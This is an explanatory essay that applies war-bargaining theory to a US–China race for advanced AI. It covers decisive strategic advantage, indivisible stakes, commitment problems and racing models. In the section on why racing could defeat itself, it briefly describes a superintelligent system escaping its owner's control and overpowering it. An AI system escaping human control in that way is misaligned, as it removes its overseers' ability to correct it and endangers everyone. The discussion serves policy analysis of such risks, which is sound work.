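# Uncertainty about decisive strategic advantage and whether the stakes of advanced AI can be divided

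## What an indivisible stake is, and what is unknown about leading in AI

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could dominate every rival and none could constrain it afterwards. Nobody knows whether the first state to build very advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would gain such a lead, but the question affects how states deal with one another before anyone has built it. Two leading states, such as the United States and China, can race for the technology or agree beforehand to share what it brings, including income, military power and control over how people use the systems. If the winner of a race would end up holding everything, a share may look worthless, and the winner may seem likely to break any promise to share. Political scientists call such a prize an indivisible stake, meaning a disputed good that nobody can split in a way that all parties prefer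 to fighting or racing for it.

The idea comes from the study of war. Wars destroy lives and wealth, so two states that fight and then settle would both have been better off agreeing to the same settlement without fighting. The central puzzle about war, according to the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), is why states fight anyway. Even if one state expects to gain more than it loses, its opponent also has losses, and the two could avoid both by settling first. An explanation of a war therefore has to show what kept them from doing so. An AI race poses the same puzzle if racing destroys something that both sides would rather keep.

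### The bargaining model

This version of the argument comes from Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Let the whole prize be worth 1. If the two sides fight, the first wins everything with probability p, the second wins everything with probability 1 − p, and the fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize. On average, fighting is worth p(1 − d) to the first side and (1 − p)(1 − d) to the second, which add up to 1 − d. A settlement preserves the full 1, so the two sides have an extra d to divide, which makes a deal possible.

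If p = 0.6 and d = 0.2, fighting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to the first side, so it will reject any smaller share. Fighting is worth 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to the second side, so it will reject any split that gives the first side more than 0.68. Any share for the first side between 0.48 and 0.68 leaves both better off than a fight would, and these settlements make up the bargaining range. The width of the range, here 0.2, always equals d, because the upper end is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d) and the lower end is p(1 − d).

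The width of the range does not depend on p. If p rises to 0.9, the range moves to between 0.72 and 0.92, which is much worse for the second side but just as wide. In this model, a large imbalance of power changes the terms of a bargain, but a bargain is still possible.

Fearon gives the same result in dollars. Two players can split $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth an average of $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each of them at least $31. The result depends on three assumptions. First, there is some true probability that one side would win, even if the sides do not know it. Second, neither side has a taste for gambling with the stakes. If both are risk-averse, meaning that they would accept somewhat less than the average value of a gamble to avoid it, some splits are better for both than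 fighting even if fighting costs nothing. Third, the sides can divide the prize at any point they like, which they cannot do if the prize is indivisible.

It is harder to say what d consists of in an AI race than in a war. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) names three dangers that a race to artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would heighten: war between great powers, loss of human control over the systems, and the undermining of liberal democracy. The first two would hurt everyone. Washington would count the harm to liberal democracy as a loss and Beijing might not, so using a single d for both sides is a simplification. Fearon avoids it by giving each side its own cost of fighting, c₁ and c₂, so the range runs from p − c₁ to p + c₂.

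His version also matters for AI because its cost terms measure what a side loses relative to what it could win. Suppose a race costs each side a fixed amount equal to 0.1 of an ordinary prize. The bargaining range is then 0.2 wide. If both sides come to believe that the prize is a hundred times larger, because it now includes lasting dominance, the same cost is only 0.001 of it and the range shrinks to 0.002. A deal still exists, but the sides could easily miss it. In Powell's version the range doesn't shrink, because the damage is a fixed fraction of the prize. Which version fits a race better depends on whether higher stakes make the race more destructive, and Katzke and Futerman give a reason to think that they do. On their account, the risk of war rises because states that put survival first believe that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage.

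### Three explanations for failure

If a range of deals better than war always exists, something must keep states from reaching one. Fearon finds three possible obstacles that are consistent with leaders being rational.

Private information is the first of them. A government knows more than its opponent about its own forces and willingness to fight, and it has reasons to lie about them. This can close the range if, for example, the first side puts its chance of winning at 0.9 and the second puts its own at 0.7. With d = 0.2, the first will hold out for 0.72 and the second for 0.56, a total of 1.28 when there is only 1 to share. An honest exchange of what each side knows would bring their estimates together and show them the deal, but each side gains by overstating its strength, or by hiding it to keep a surprise, so neither can believe the other. Fearon points to the 1904 war between Russia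 and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew its own army better than Russia did, but it could not prove any of this to the Russians without revealing how it planned to fight.

Commitment problems can arise even when neither side has secrets. A deal that is better for both sides fails because one of them will later have the reason and the power to break it. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff in town, neither can make a believable promise not to shoot. Repeated interaction doesn't help, because a man who wrongly trusts the other is killed in the first round.

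Preventive war follows a similar logic over time. Suppose that the first side's chance of winning is 0.6 today and will be 0.95 next year, with d still at 0.2. The second side could get 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 by fighting now. Next year it could get only 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 by fighting, and the first side would have no reason to leave it much more. Both sides would be better off than in a war today if the first side promised the second a lasting 0.4, but nothing would hold the first side to that promise once it was stronger, so the second side fights now. In Fearon's account, the declining state goes to war because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked.

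An indivisible prize can prevent a deal. If p = 0.6 and d = 0.2, as before, but the whole prize must go to one side, the first side's share can only be 0 or 1. Neither lies between 0.48 and 0.68, so the side that would get nothing prefers to fight. When the prize is only partly indivisible, whether a deal is possible depends on which splits are permitted. If the parties can also choose an even split, 0.5 is inside the range and they can agree on it. But if p rises to 0.8, the range moves to between 0.64 and 0.84, which excludes the even split, and they can no longer reach a deal.

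### Why Fearon doubted the third explanation

Fearon found indivisibility the least compelling of the three for several reasons, although he granted that its logic holds. He leaves it out of the article's abstract, where he writes that "essentially just two mechanisms" can resolve the puzzle.

Most disputes between states have many parts. A quarrel over a province is also about its ports, its taxes, the rights of its people and the troops that either side may station there, so the parties can trade one item for another even when no single item can be divided. They can also link the dispute to an unrelated one, or make a side payment, which is something of value from outside the disputed good. A side payment turns an all-or-nothing prize into a divisible one. In the running example, the first side could take the whole prize and give the other money or goods worth 0.42, and both would do better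 than by fighting. Princes once routinely bought and sold territory. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

When even payment is ruled out, the parties can take turns or draw lots. A lottery that gives the first side the prize with probability 0.58 is worth 0.58 to it on average and 0.42 to the other side, and it destroys nothing. Fearon mentions Mafia bosses who avoided destructive wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among their families.

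Fearon acknowledges that dividing a stake is not easy for states. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince would sit on the Spanish throne. Presumably nobody considered having the candidates reign in alternate years, which would have broken so many conventions that no one could have made it work at home. The rise of nationalism also made it much harder for leaders to trade land than it had been for seventeenth- and eighteenth-century kings. Fearon concludes that international issues may often be indivisible in effect, but usually because of domestic politics or some other mechanism, and seldom because of the issue itself. Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem.

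How well these doubts apply to AI depends on what the winner would get. An AI industry has many parts that can be traded, including chips, data centres, access to models and the income from all of them. Power over every other state is different, because a payment or a lottery settles a dispute only if the loser can accept the result, and a state dominated by another cannot collect what it is owed. We therefore can't say whether the stake is divisible without knowing whether winning would bring that kind of power.

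### What nobody knows about leading

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual definition of decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*: a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A state with the strongest army or the largest economy does not meet this standard if others can still resist. The power to destroy is not enough either. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may be a much higher bar than the threat of destruction. For example, several states can already devastate one another with nuclear weapons, but none of them rules the others.

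Arguments about an AI race often conflate three questions about this advantage. The first, represented by p, is who will win, meaning who will be first to build AI of the relevant kind. The second is whether winning would confer a decisive strategic advantage, and q is the probability that it would. The third is how long the dominance would last.

It is easy to confuse p and q, because a confident statement about either sounds like a statement about the whole. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates. They keep p at 0.6 and assume for simplicity that q is the same whichever side wins. The first side then dominates with probability p × q and the second with probability (1 − p) × q. Otherwise, neither does.

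| q | First side dominates | Second side dominates | Neither dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.10 |

The race is equally close in every row, but the states are competing for different things. In the top row, they are most likely competing for a commercial and military lead that others can contest, and states have long experience of bargaining over such leads. In the bottom row, each side faces a serious chance of falling permanently under the other's power.

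Some of the best-known writing on the subject assumes that q is 1 and treats only p as uncertain. In *The free world must prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner states that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage" and asks whether the United States and its allies can stay ahead of China. People who want the two countries to cooperate can make the same assumption. In the main example of Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), the United States and China agree that, without a deal, one of them will gain the decisive advantage and each has a 50 per cent chance of doing so. Here p is 0.5 and q is 1. This assumption simplifies the example, but it prevents the example from showing what happens to a deal when the parties doubt that any power will become dominant.

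Such doubts are reasonable. Daniel Kokotajlo argues in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project could pull far enough ahead even if AI improves gradually, but he also reports the objection that the Industrial Revolution concentrated power in a few nations, and there were always at least a few, which kept each other in check. On this view, an AI leader would face rivals whose own AI was also improving fast, so it would have to outpace all of them together. The evidence on whether leads last does not settle q.

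How long an advantage lasts also matters, because it can be decisive at one date and useless at a later one. A technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, as the EA Forum entry points out, and domination may require safety from future attacks as well as present ones. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949. A state that expects a rival's dominance to pass can plan to wait it out, and the two sides could conceivably divide the stake over time by taking turns. Neither is possible if the dominance is permanent. Someone who gives a high figure for q has therefore said little about the size of the stake unless they also say how long the advantage would last.

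### Shared uncertainty and private information

All three questions are uncertain, but the uncertainty is of more than one kind. Part of what bears on p is private information in Fearon's sense, since each government knows more than its rival does about the state of its own laboratories, its stock of chips and how much it is prepared to spend. Neither government knows whether the winner of the race could then dominate the world, so that uncertainty is shared. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because a laboratory that has watched its own systems speed up its research has learned a little about q that outsiders have not.

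Private information can close the bargaining range because it allows each side to be more hopeful than the other thinks it should be. Shared uncertainty does not do this by itself. Fearon relies on a standard principle from the economist John Harsanyi, that rational parties with the same information about an uncertain event should hold the same beliefs about it. If both states put q at 0.5, their demands still fit inside a single prize, even if that estimate is badly wrong. The deals that Forethought describes require the outcome to be unknown but do not require the parties to disagree about the odds, much as a householder and an insurer can agree on a policy without either of them knowing whether the house will burn.

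The remedies also differ. Inspection or a costly demonstration of strength can in principle reveal private information, but not a fact that nobody knows. Two governments that disclosed everything to each other would still have to guess q. They also have less room to deceive each other when neither knows q, although either could still misstate what it believes.

Harsanyi's principle is strict, and the theory fits AI poorly here because well-informed people who have read the same public material give very different answers on whether a lead in AI would be decisive. Fearon allows that military analysts may draw different conclusions from the same facts because the world is complicated and they differ in how well they cope with it. He classifies such disagreement as bounded rationality, outside the strictly rational account. If American and Chinese officials differed over q in this way, with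 each government more confident than the other that its own victory would be decisive, their demands could add up to more than the prize even though neither was hiding anything.

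## The view that the stakes are truly all or nothing

On this view, q is close to 1 and the winner's dominance never ends. The argument is that AI systems become good enough to do AI research, so the state with the best systems also improves them fastest, and a small lead widens. The leader then uses its lead to build weapons that no rival can resist. After that, nobody can hold it to a promise, including a promise to share. The state that comes second keeps only what the winner chooses to leave it, so before the race a state should value second place at almost nothing.

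### From faster research to permanent dominance

Aschenbrenner gives the best-known version in *Situational Awareness*. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night, and expects them to fit a century of military progress into less than ten years. His comparison is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and the American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. A few months might be enough if AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in that time.

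Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons. The hardest step in the chain is from a technological lead to dominance over a state that can destroy cities in reply. Aschenbrenner suggests that better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, that swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Nobody has built such weapons, and he concedes that unknown scientific limits and practical difficulties could slow progress. Partial success would not be enough, because a rival that could still destroy a few American cities would have something to bargain with. Researchers can at least partly measure how much AI speeds up research and how long leads last, but they can't test in advance whether a lead would defeat a nuclear deterrent.

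### Slow progress and the size of a lead

Critics usually dispute the claim that the lead would widen, since a leader would have to outpace all its rivals combined. In a 2019 essay for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo estimates at least a 30 percent chance that one project could still gain a decisive strategic advantage even if progress is gradual. He starts from the judgement that, on several occasions in the past 300 years, one state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster than it was during the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year lead in that period corresponds to a lead of between three years and about four months.

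A project can get that far ahead without out-inventing everyone else. In Kokotajlo's model, every project can use all published discoveries plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets leads even if its rivals together discover far more. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thinks a single AI project leaks less than a whole economy and needs to keep its secrets for only a few years. Other states could pool their research against the leader, but he expects this to be harder than organising a trade embargo, and a coalition that managed it would in effect be another project that could become dominant.

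In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo acknowledged a mistake in this argument. He had confused a lead measured in discoveries with a lead measured in time. Suppose a project has 300 discoveries that its rival lacks, and the rival makes 100 a year, so the project is three years ahead. If progress becomes ten times faster, the rival makes 1,000 a year, and the same 300 discoveries put the project less than four months ahead. The lead needed for dominance also falls, from 30 years to 3, so the project still has a tenth of the lead it needs.

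How the lead changes from there depends on where the leader's progress comes from. If all projects rely on their own secret discoveries, the lead in time stays constant. Kokotajlo compares them to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. A constant three-year lead would become decisive once progress was ten times faster. But if 90 percent of the leader's progress comes from published work that its rivals can also use, the lead in time shrinks dramatically.

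He concluded that his original argument was wrong, but still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive for anyone who could keep it. He also thought that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably gain a decisive advantage. In the corrected argument, dominance depends on concentration and secrecy, and fast progress alone gives little reason to expect it. Katzke and Futerman argue that the slow route is also difficult because rivals would see where it was heading and have time to spy on the leader or attack it.

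### Why a treaty might not hold

If a lead of months can be decisive, states also have trouble agreeing not to seek one. Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful" because "breakout" is too easy, meaning a party could abandon the agreement and reach superintelligence before the others could respond. He contrasts this with nuclear arms control in the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union made large cuts but kept thousands of weapons each, so secretly building more would have gained either side little. A world with no nuclear weapons would be less stable, because the first state to rebuild a few could threaten everyone else. He thinks a ban on superintelligence would be unstable in the same way, because each side would be tempted to cheat and would fear that the other was about to.

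The strength of this argument depends on how long a breakout takes. If a secret project needs two years and its rivals notice after six months, they can restart their own work or attack the project. If it needs three months, they may notice too late.

Aschenbrenner wants a deal with China, but only once the United States is clearly going to win. China would accept limits on the spread of superintelligence, and in return the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits. This fits badly with the claim that second place is worth almost nothing. If China could rely on the promise, second place would be worth a good deal, and the two states might agree on it sooner. If China could not rely on it, the offer would do little to prevent the last-ditch sabotage that Aschenbrenner hopes to avoid. He expects states to have strong incentives to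 disable an enemy's computing clusters before its lead becomes irreversible.

### A race in which waiting has no value

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) formally models the all-or-nothing premise. The model draws on real-options theory, which treats an irreversible investment as an option that the investor can use now or keep for later. Waiting has value under uncertainty because the investor may learn in time that the investment would fail. The theory predicts that firms will often delay when a technology is volatile, and that sufficient volatility can make them delay even in a winner-takes-all race. The United States and China are speeding up instead. *The Suicide Region*, the first version of Tan's paper, presents this as a puzzle.

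The players are two states, each able to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work that people do. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and produces a prize V, of which the follower gets a share S and the leader keeps the rest. With probability 1 − π it is unsafe, and each state suffers a loss D, which is a separate quantity from d in the bargaining model. On average the two states get:

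- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

In older models of patent races, a firm that fails loses at most what it invested. In Tan's model, the follower can suffer the loss D without deploying anything, because a catastrophe would affect it too. It also loses its independence if the leader succeeds, which Tan represents by setting S close to zero.

Some invented numbers show how this produces a race. Let I = 1, π = 0.8, D = 20, V = 4 and S = 0. The leader expects 3.2 − 4 − 1 = −1.8 and the follower expects −4. Each state expects to lose by deploying but to lose more if its rival deploys first, so each tries to go first. If D doubles to 40, both payoffs fall by 4 and the leader is still better off than the follower by 2.2. A disaster that would hit both sides equally gives neither a reason to let the other go first, which Tan calls the cancellation effect.

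With the original numbers, leading beats following whenever V is above 1.25, but deployment is worth its risks only when V is above 6.25. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. It grows with D, because a larger disaster raises the upper limit but not the lower one. The race gets worse if each state trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. If a state gives its own system an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 70 percent, going first is worth an additional 0.1 × D to it, so its incentive to race now increases with the size of the disaster.

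States move early in the model because the one that waits gets nothing, not because the value of AGI is volatile. That value fluctuates, but the size of the fluctuations affects neither limit, as Tan acknowledges. Both limits come from comparing payoffs at the moment of deployment, so states would still move early if the value were steady.

Much of the result depends on setting S, the follower's share of the prize, near zero. Leading beats following only when V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), and this threshold rises to infinity as S approaches one half. A follower guaranteed half the prize would have no reason to hurry, however large D was. In the example, the suicide region disappears once S reaches 4/9, or about 44 percent. Tan takes the near-zero share from earlier writing on superintelligence, so the result is a consequence of assuming an all-or-nothing prize, not evidence that the prize is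 all or nothing.

Tan also assumes that somebody will deploy. The calculation compares leading with following. It omits the case where neither state deploys and each gets 0, which both would prefer to −1.8 or −4. Tan argues that the race has already begun, so each state must take its rival's acceleration as given. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model the choice before a race starts. By Tan's account, they find that cooperation can be stable when the harm from unsafe AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

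Tan's view of monitoring is close to Aschenbrenner's worry about breakout. Reliable monitoring reassures both states while neither can deploy soon. When deployment is near, it can have the opposite effect, because a state that learns it is about to lose may deploy an unsafe system in self-defence.

### Why racing could defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence would endanger even the state that wins it. They derive this from the same assumptions used to argue for racing, which are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival.

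A state that expects to lose everything has reason to attack the leader's data centres and chip factories before the leader finishes its AI project. The leader could avoid an attack if the trailing state had not noticed what was at stake, but then the two would not be racing. It could try to hide the project, but that would be hard with one so large. Or the trailing state might hold off because it still hoped to win, but that requires a close race, which leaves no time to spare for safety. Aschenbrenner wants an American lead of about two years to leave time for safety work, but on this argument such a lead would give China its strongest reason to attack.

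The leader might also lose control of the system it built. A system with a decisive advantage has to beat every other military and AI, which probably requires a very rapid jump in ability and so leaves little time to develop methods of control. If the system escaped control, it could overpower its owner as well. Even if the leader kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over the rest of their own country and could use it to carry out a coup.

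Katzke and Futerman use a numerical example to show why a state might go ahead anyway. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and gives itself a 90 percent chance of controlling it and a 10 percent chance of a disaster that threatens human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, and it regards Chinese dominance as just as bad as that disaster. Building therefore carries half the risk of holding back, so a state that puts survival first will build. But the same figures imply that it would hold back if an agreement cut the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 percent.

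They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. Their illustrative payoffs to one of the states are:

| | Other state holds back | Other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This state races | 2 | 1 |

Each state does better by matching the other's choice to race or hold back. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and both states prefer mutual restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a state would do better by racing even if the other held back, so it would race whatever the other did.

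Two states that cannot divide a prize can still agree that neither will take it. They will race only if winning alone is better than leaving the prize unclaimed, or if they cannot trust each other enough to leave it. Such an agreement would not settle how to share superintelligence if they later chose to build it.

### How much trust restraint requires

With the payoffs in the table, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. The threshold is so low because they chose 2 as the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 9, the threshold would rise to one half, and if it were above 10, a state should race even if it were certain the other would hold back.

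In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a state that races alone wins unless it loses control of its AI. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, racing alone becomes worse than mutual restraint once the chance of losing control exceeds 10 percent. A state cannot lose the race when it races alone or when nobody races, so this threshold does not depend on how bad losing would be. Fear of domination by a rival, however strong, therefore cannot turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma.

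All-or-nothing stakes raise the amount of trust a state needs before it holds back. Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing control is worth −9 and has a 20 percent chance of happening, and each side is equally likely to win if both race. If losing to the rival is worth −1, a state should hold back when it sees more than a 44 percent chance that the other will. If losing to the rival is worth −9, that threshold rises to 80 percent. These figures are only illustrative, but they show where Aschenbrenner's argument is strongest. States that expect the loser to be permanently dominated need much better assurance that nobody is cheating, and a fast breakout makes that assurance harder to get.

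Governments also have to believe in the danger. Leaders who put the chance of losing control at 1 percent would face a prisoner's dilemma under the same payoffs, and no inspection regime would remove the temptation to race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a single round of that game between the United States and China, in which mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

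Kokotajlo, who has long taken decisive advantage seriously, now favours restraint. According to Lawfare, "AI 2040", a policy roadmap he wrote with many co-authors, proposes that the United States and China make their AI research highly transparent to prevent a race and delay superintelligence.

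## The view that indivisibility is a commitment problem

A state might refuse a share of what a rival's AI will bring because the prize cannot be divided or because the rival's promise to share it cannot be trusted. Powell argues that the first problem is always an instance of the second. He grants that some goods are indivisible, but shows that even then there is an agreement both sides would prefer to fighting. They fight because nothing would make the side that loses under the agreement keep to it.

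### A lottery in place of a war

Suppose a territory must go whole to one side or the other. War is in effect a lottery that gives it to the first side with probability p = 0.6 and destroys a fraction d = 0.2 of its value, as before. On average, war is worth 0.48 to the first side and 0.32 to the second. If the two sides instead drew lots at the same odds, nothing would be destroyed, and the draw would be worth 0.6 to the first side and 0.4 to the second. Both would do better, and their gains of 0.12 and 0.08 add up to d. Because a draw can match the odds of any war, Powell concludes that an agreement both sides prefer to war exists whenever fighting destroys some value.

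Fearon had suggested lotteries, but his argument that a bargaining range exists assumed that neither side enjoys gambling with the stakes. Powell can drop this assumption because the lottery gives each side the same odds as war without destroying any of the prize. Suppose each government cares so much about complete victory that it values a share x of the prize at x², so that half the prize is worth only a quarter of the whole. Winning the war, which leaves 0.8 of the prize, is then worth 0.8² = 0.64. Given their chances of winning, the war is worth 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.384 to the first side and 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.256 to the second. To match those values with a guaranteed share, the first side would need 62 percent of the prize and the second 51 percent, a total of 113 percent. The lottery is worth 0.6 to the first side and 0.4 to the second, so both prefer it to war.

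The argument requires the sides to agree on the odds. Powell assumes they do, because he wants to study wars in which private information plays no part. If the sides held the over-confident estimates from the earlier example of private information, no draw could satisfy both.

### Binding the loser

Powell compares the lottery to binding arbitration. Two firms in a contract dispute can go to court or let an arbitrator decide. If each has about the same chance of winning either way, both prefer arbitration because it costs less. But they gain little from arbitration if the loser can ignore the ruling and sue anyway. States that draw lots for a territory have no court to make the result binding.

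Before the draw, the second side prefers the draw, which is worth 0.4 to it, to war, which is worth 0.32. If it loses the draw, it has nothing, and war is still worth 0.32, so it fights. The first side would also fight if it lost, because war is worth 0.48 to it. Both sides can foresee this, so the draw doesn't settle the dispute.

A division inside the bargaining range does not have this weakness. If the sides could split the territory 0.58 to 0.42, neither would gain by attacking afterwards as long as p and d stayed the same, so they would need no court to enforce the split. Indivisibility therefore matters even if Powell is right that an agreement always exists, because an agreement over an indivisible prize needs someone to enforce it.

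### When one side is growing stronger

Even when a prize can be divided, the sides can also be unable to reach a lasting settlement if the balance of power is changing. Powell took up this problem because private information explains some wars poorly. Fighters in a civil war usually know each other's strength after a few years, yet of the 123 civil wars that started between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. In the 1930s Britain was at first unsure how much Hitler wanted, and it went to war after becoming more confident that he wanted more than it would ever concede. Learning more about him made war more likely, so a lack of information cannot have been its only cause.

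To see how a shift in power can cause a war, suppose that the prize yields a benefit worth 1 every year. Each side values next year's benefit at w times this year's, where w is a little below 1, so the whole stream is worth 1 + w + w² + …, or 1/(1 − w). The first side would win a war with probability p this year and p + Δ from next year on. The second side can expect:

- If it fights now: (1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 − w)
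- If it settles: at most 1 + w[1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d)]/(1 − w)

The second expression describes the best settlement that the second side could hope for. It takes the whole benefit this year. From next year the first side could get (p + Δ)(1 − d) a year by fighting and will accept no less, so the second side keeps the remainder. If we multiply both expressions by 1 − w and let w approach 1, the one good year stops counting, and the second side fights if

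(1 − p)(1 − d) > 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d).

This simplifies to Δ(1 − d) > d. The left side is the increase in what the first side can take by force, and the right side is the total that the two save by not fighting. With d = 0.2, a settlement fails if Δ is above 0.25.

In the earlier example of preventive war, the first side's chance of winning rose from 0.6 to 0.95, and the second side expected to be left with little more than 0.04. Powell's calculation leaves the second side with more, because it assumes that the first will never ask for more than it could get by fighting. That is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, which leaves 0.24. The second side can get 0.32 by fighting now, so the settlement still fails. If the first side's chance rose only to 0.85, the second side could expect 0.32 whether it fought now or settled later.

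The limit depends heavily on how destructive the fighting would be. With d = 0.5 it is 1, so no shift can exceed it and the sides always have a settlement that holds. With d = 0.05 it is only about 0.05. A state that could stop a rival's AI project with little destruction, for example by sabotaging a few data centres, would therefore have reason to act against a small shift. A state that expected sabotage to lead to nuclear war would tolerate a much larger one.

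The same limit applies to the advantage of striking first. Suppose the first side wins with probability p + f if it attacks first and p − f if the other side does. A side that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which amounts to a shift in power of 2f. Powell shows that no division is safe once 2f(1 − d) > d, so with d = 0.2 the limit for 2f is again 0.25.

States can also go to war when power is not shifting, if keeping the peace is expensive. They have to pay every year for the forces that deter an attack. Powell notes that a state may prefer to try once to eliminate the threat and, if it succeeds, spend the money on something else. If two AI powers each had to spend 15 percent of the prize every year to feel safe from the other, peace would leave them 0.7 to share, while a war with d = 0.2 would leave the winner 0.8.

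One reply to the argument about shifting power is that the sides could bargain over the shift itself. If a rise from 0.6 to 0.95 would cause a war, the stronger side could stop at 0.8, a rise small enough for a settlement. It could do this by giving up something it already has, which is more convincing than a promise because the rival can watch it happen. How far this helps depends on where the power comes from, since a state can dismantle a data centre but can't make its researchers forget how they trained a model.

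### Chips and models as sources of power

Some prizes also help their owner win the next dispute. Territory is the usual example, because a state can draw soldiers and taxes from it. Advanced chips and AI models are similar, because they earn money and also help their owner design weapons and build better AI. A state that gives some of them up is poorer, and it is also weaker when its rival asks for more.

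Fearon's unpublished draft *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) models this problem with two states that redivide a territory each period. One state proposes a division, and the other accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps the whole territory permanently, and each state's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous period.

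Fearon found that if the territory divides finely and the odds of winning a war change smoothly as it changes hands, some demand is always small enough that the second state would rather grant it than fight, even though each concession invites another. The second state enjoys its remaining territory for another period and loses only a little strength. The first state would rather make that demand than start a war by asking for more. The territory therefore passes to the first state gradually, without a war.

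Even without war, one side in this model can lose nearly everything, depending on how strongly the odds of winning respond to territory. Suppose that a state with 60 percent of the territory would win a war 80 percent of the time. It can demand more than it has, and each gain makes it stronger, until it holds nearly everything. Suppose instead that a state with 70 percent would win only 60 percent of the time. It then holds more than it could defend, so it concedes territory until the two reach a stable division.

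War becomes possible again in the model if the odds of winning jump. Fearon's example is a mountain range or a river, where the first foothold on the far side brings a sudden military advantage. The state on that side cannot hand over the foothold and trust its rival to ask for no more. In Fearon's version, a jump of any size can cause a war if the states are patient enough, because war has a fixed cost, which becomes negligible beside an endless stream of benefits. Powell replaced the fixed cost with a fraction d of the benefits and found that the jump has to be at least d/(1 − d), the same limit as before. When d = 0.2, this is 0.25.

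For AI, much depends on whether power rises smoothly with computing capacity. If every extra thousand chips made a state slightly stronger, two states could trade chips for concessions in small steps, although the weaker one might eventually lose almost everything. But if a certain number of chips let a state automate its AI research, and this raised its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.9, no state could safely let a rival reach that number. People who expect a rapid take-off are in effect predicting such a jump.

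Models are also harder than chips to trade in small amounts. Fearon found that if a good can be divided only into large pieces, patient states may fight rather than concede even one piece, though the size of the pieces can also keep the existing division from changing. A state that hands over a copy of a model gives the recipient all of that model's abilities at once. It can sell access by the hour to make smaller trades, but then it can still cut the buyer off.

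### A promise from a dominant state

The first state to gain a decisive strategic advantage would be the extreme case of a rising power. States keep ordinary treaties partly because they would lose trade and allies by breaking them, but a dominant state could do without the goodwill of others.

Powell's inequality may understate the difficulty, because it assumes that a war next year would be as destructive as a war now. A dominant state might be able to force a surrender with almost no destruction and then take the whole prize. If its rival gives great weight to the future, waiting is therefore worth almost nothing, and the rival would do better to fight at once, even with a poor chance of winning. A 5 percent chance is worth 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04.

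But the model also makes war too attractive, because its worst outcome is losing the prize. A nuclear war could leave a country far worse off than living under a rival's rule. If fighting would do the weaker state additional harm equal to a tenth of the prize, a 5 percent chance of winning is no longer worth taking. The calculation also treats dominance as certain, and a lower q would weaken the case for attacking early.

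On this view, a state's only reason to object to a rival's superintelligence is what the rival could do with it. If the leading state could guarantee that it would leave other countries alone and share the wealth, most rivals would much prefer that to a war they would probably lose. The wealth is easy to divide, so proponents of this view look for ways to enforce a division and worry less about how to divide the stakes.

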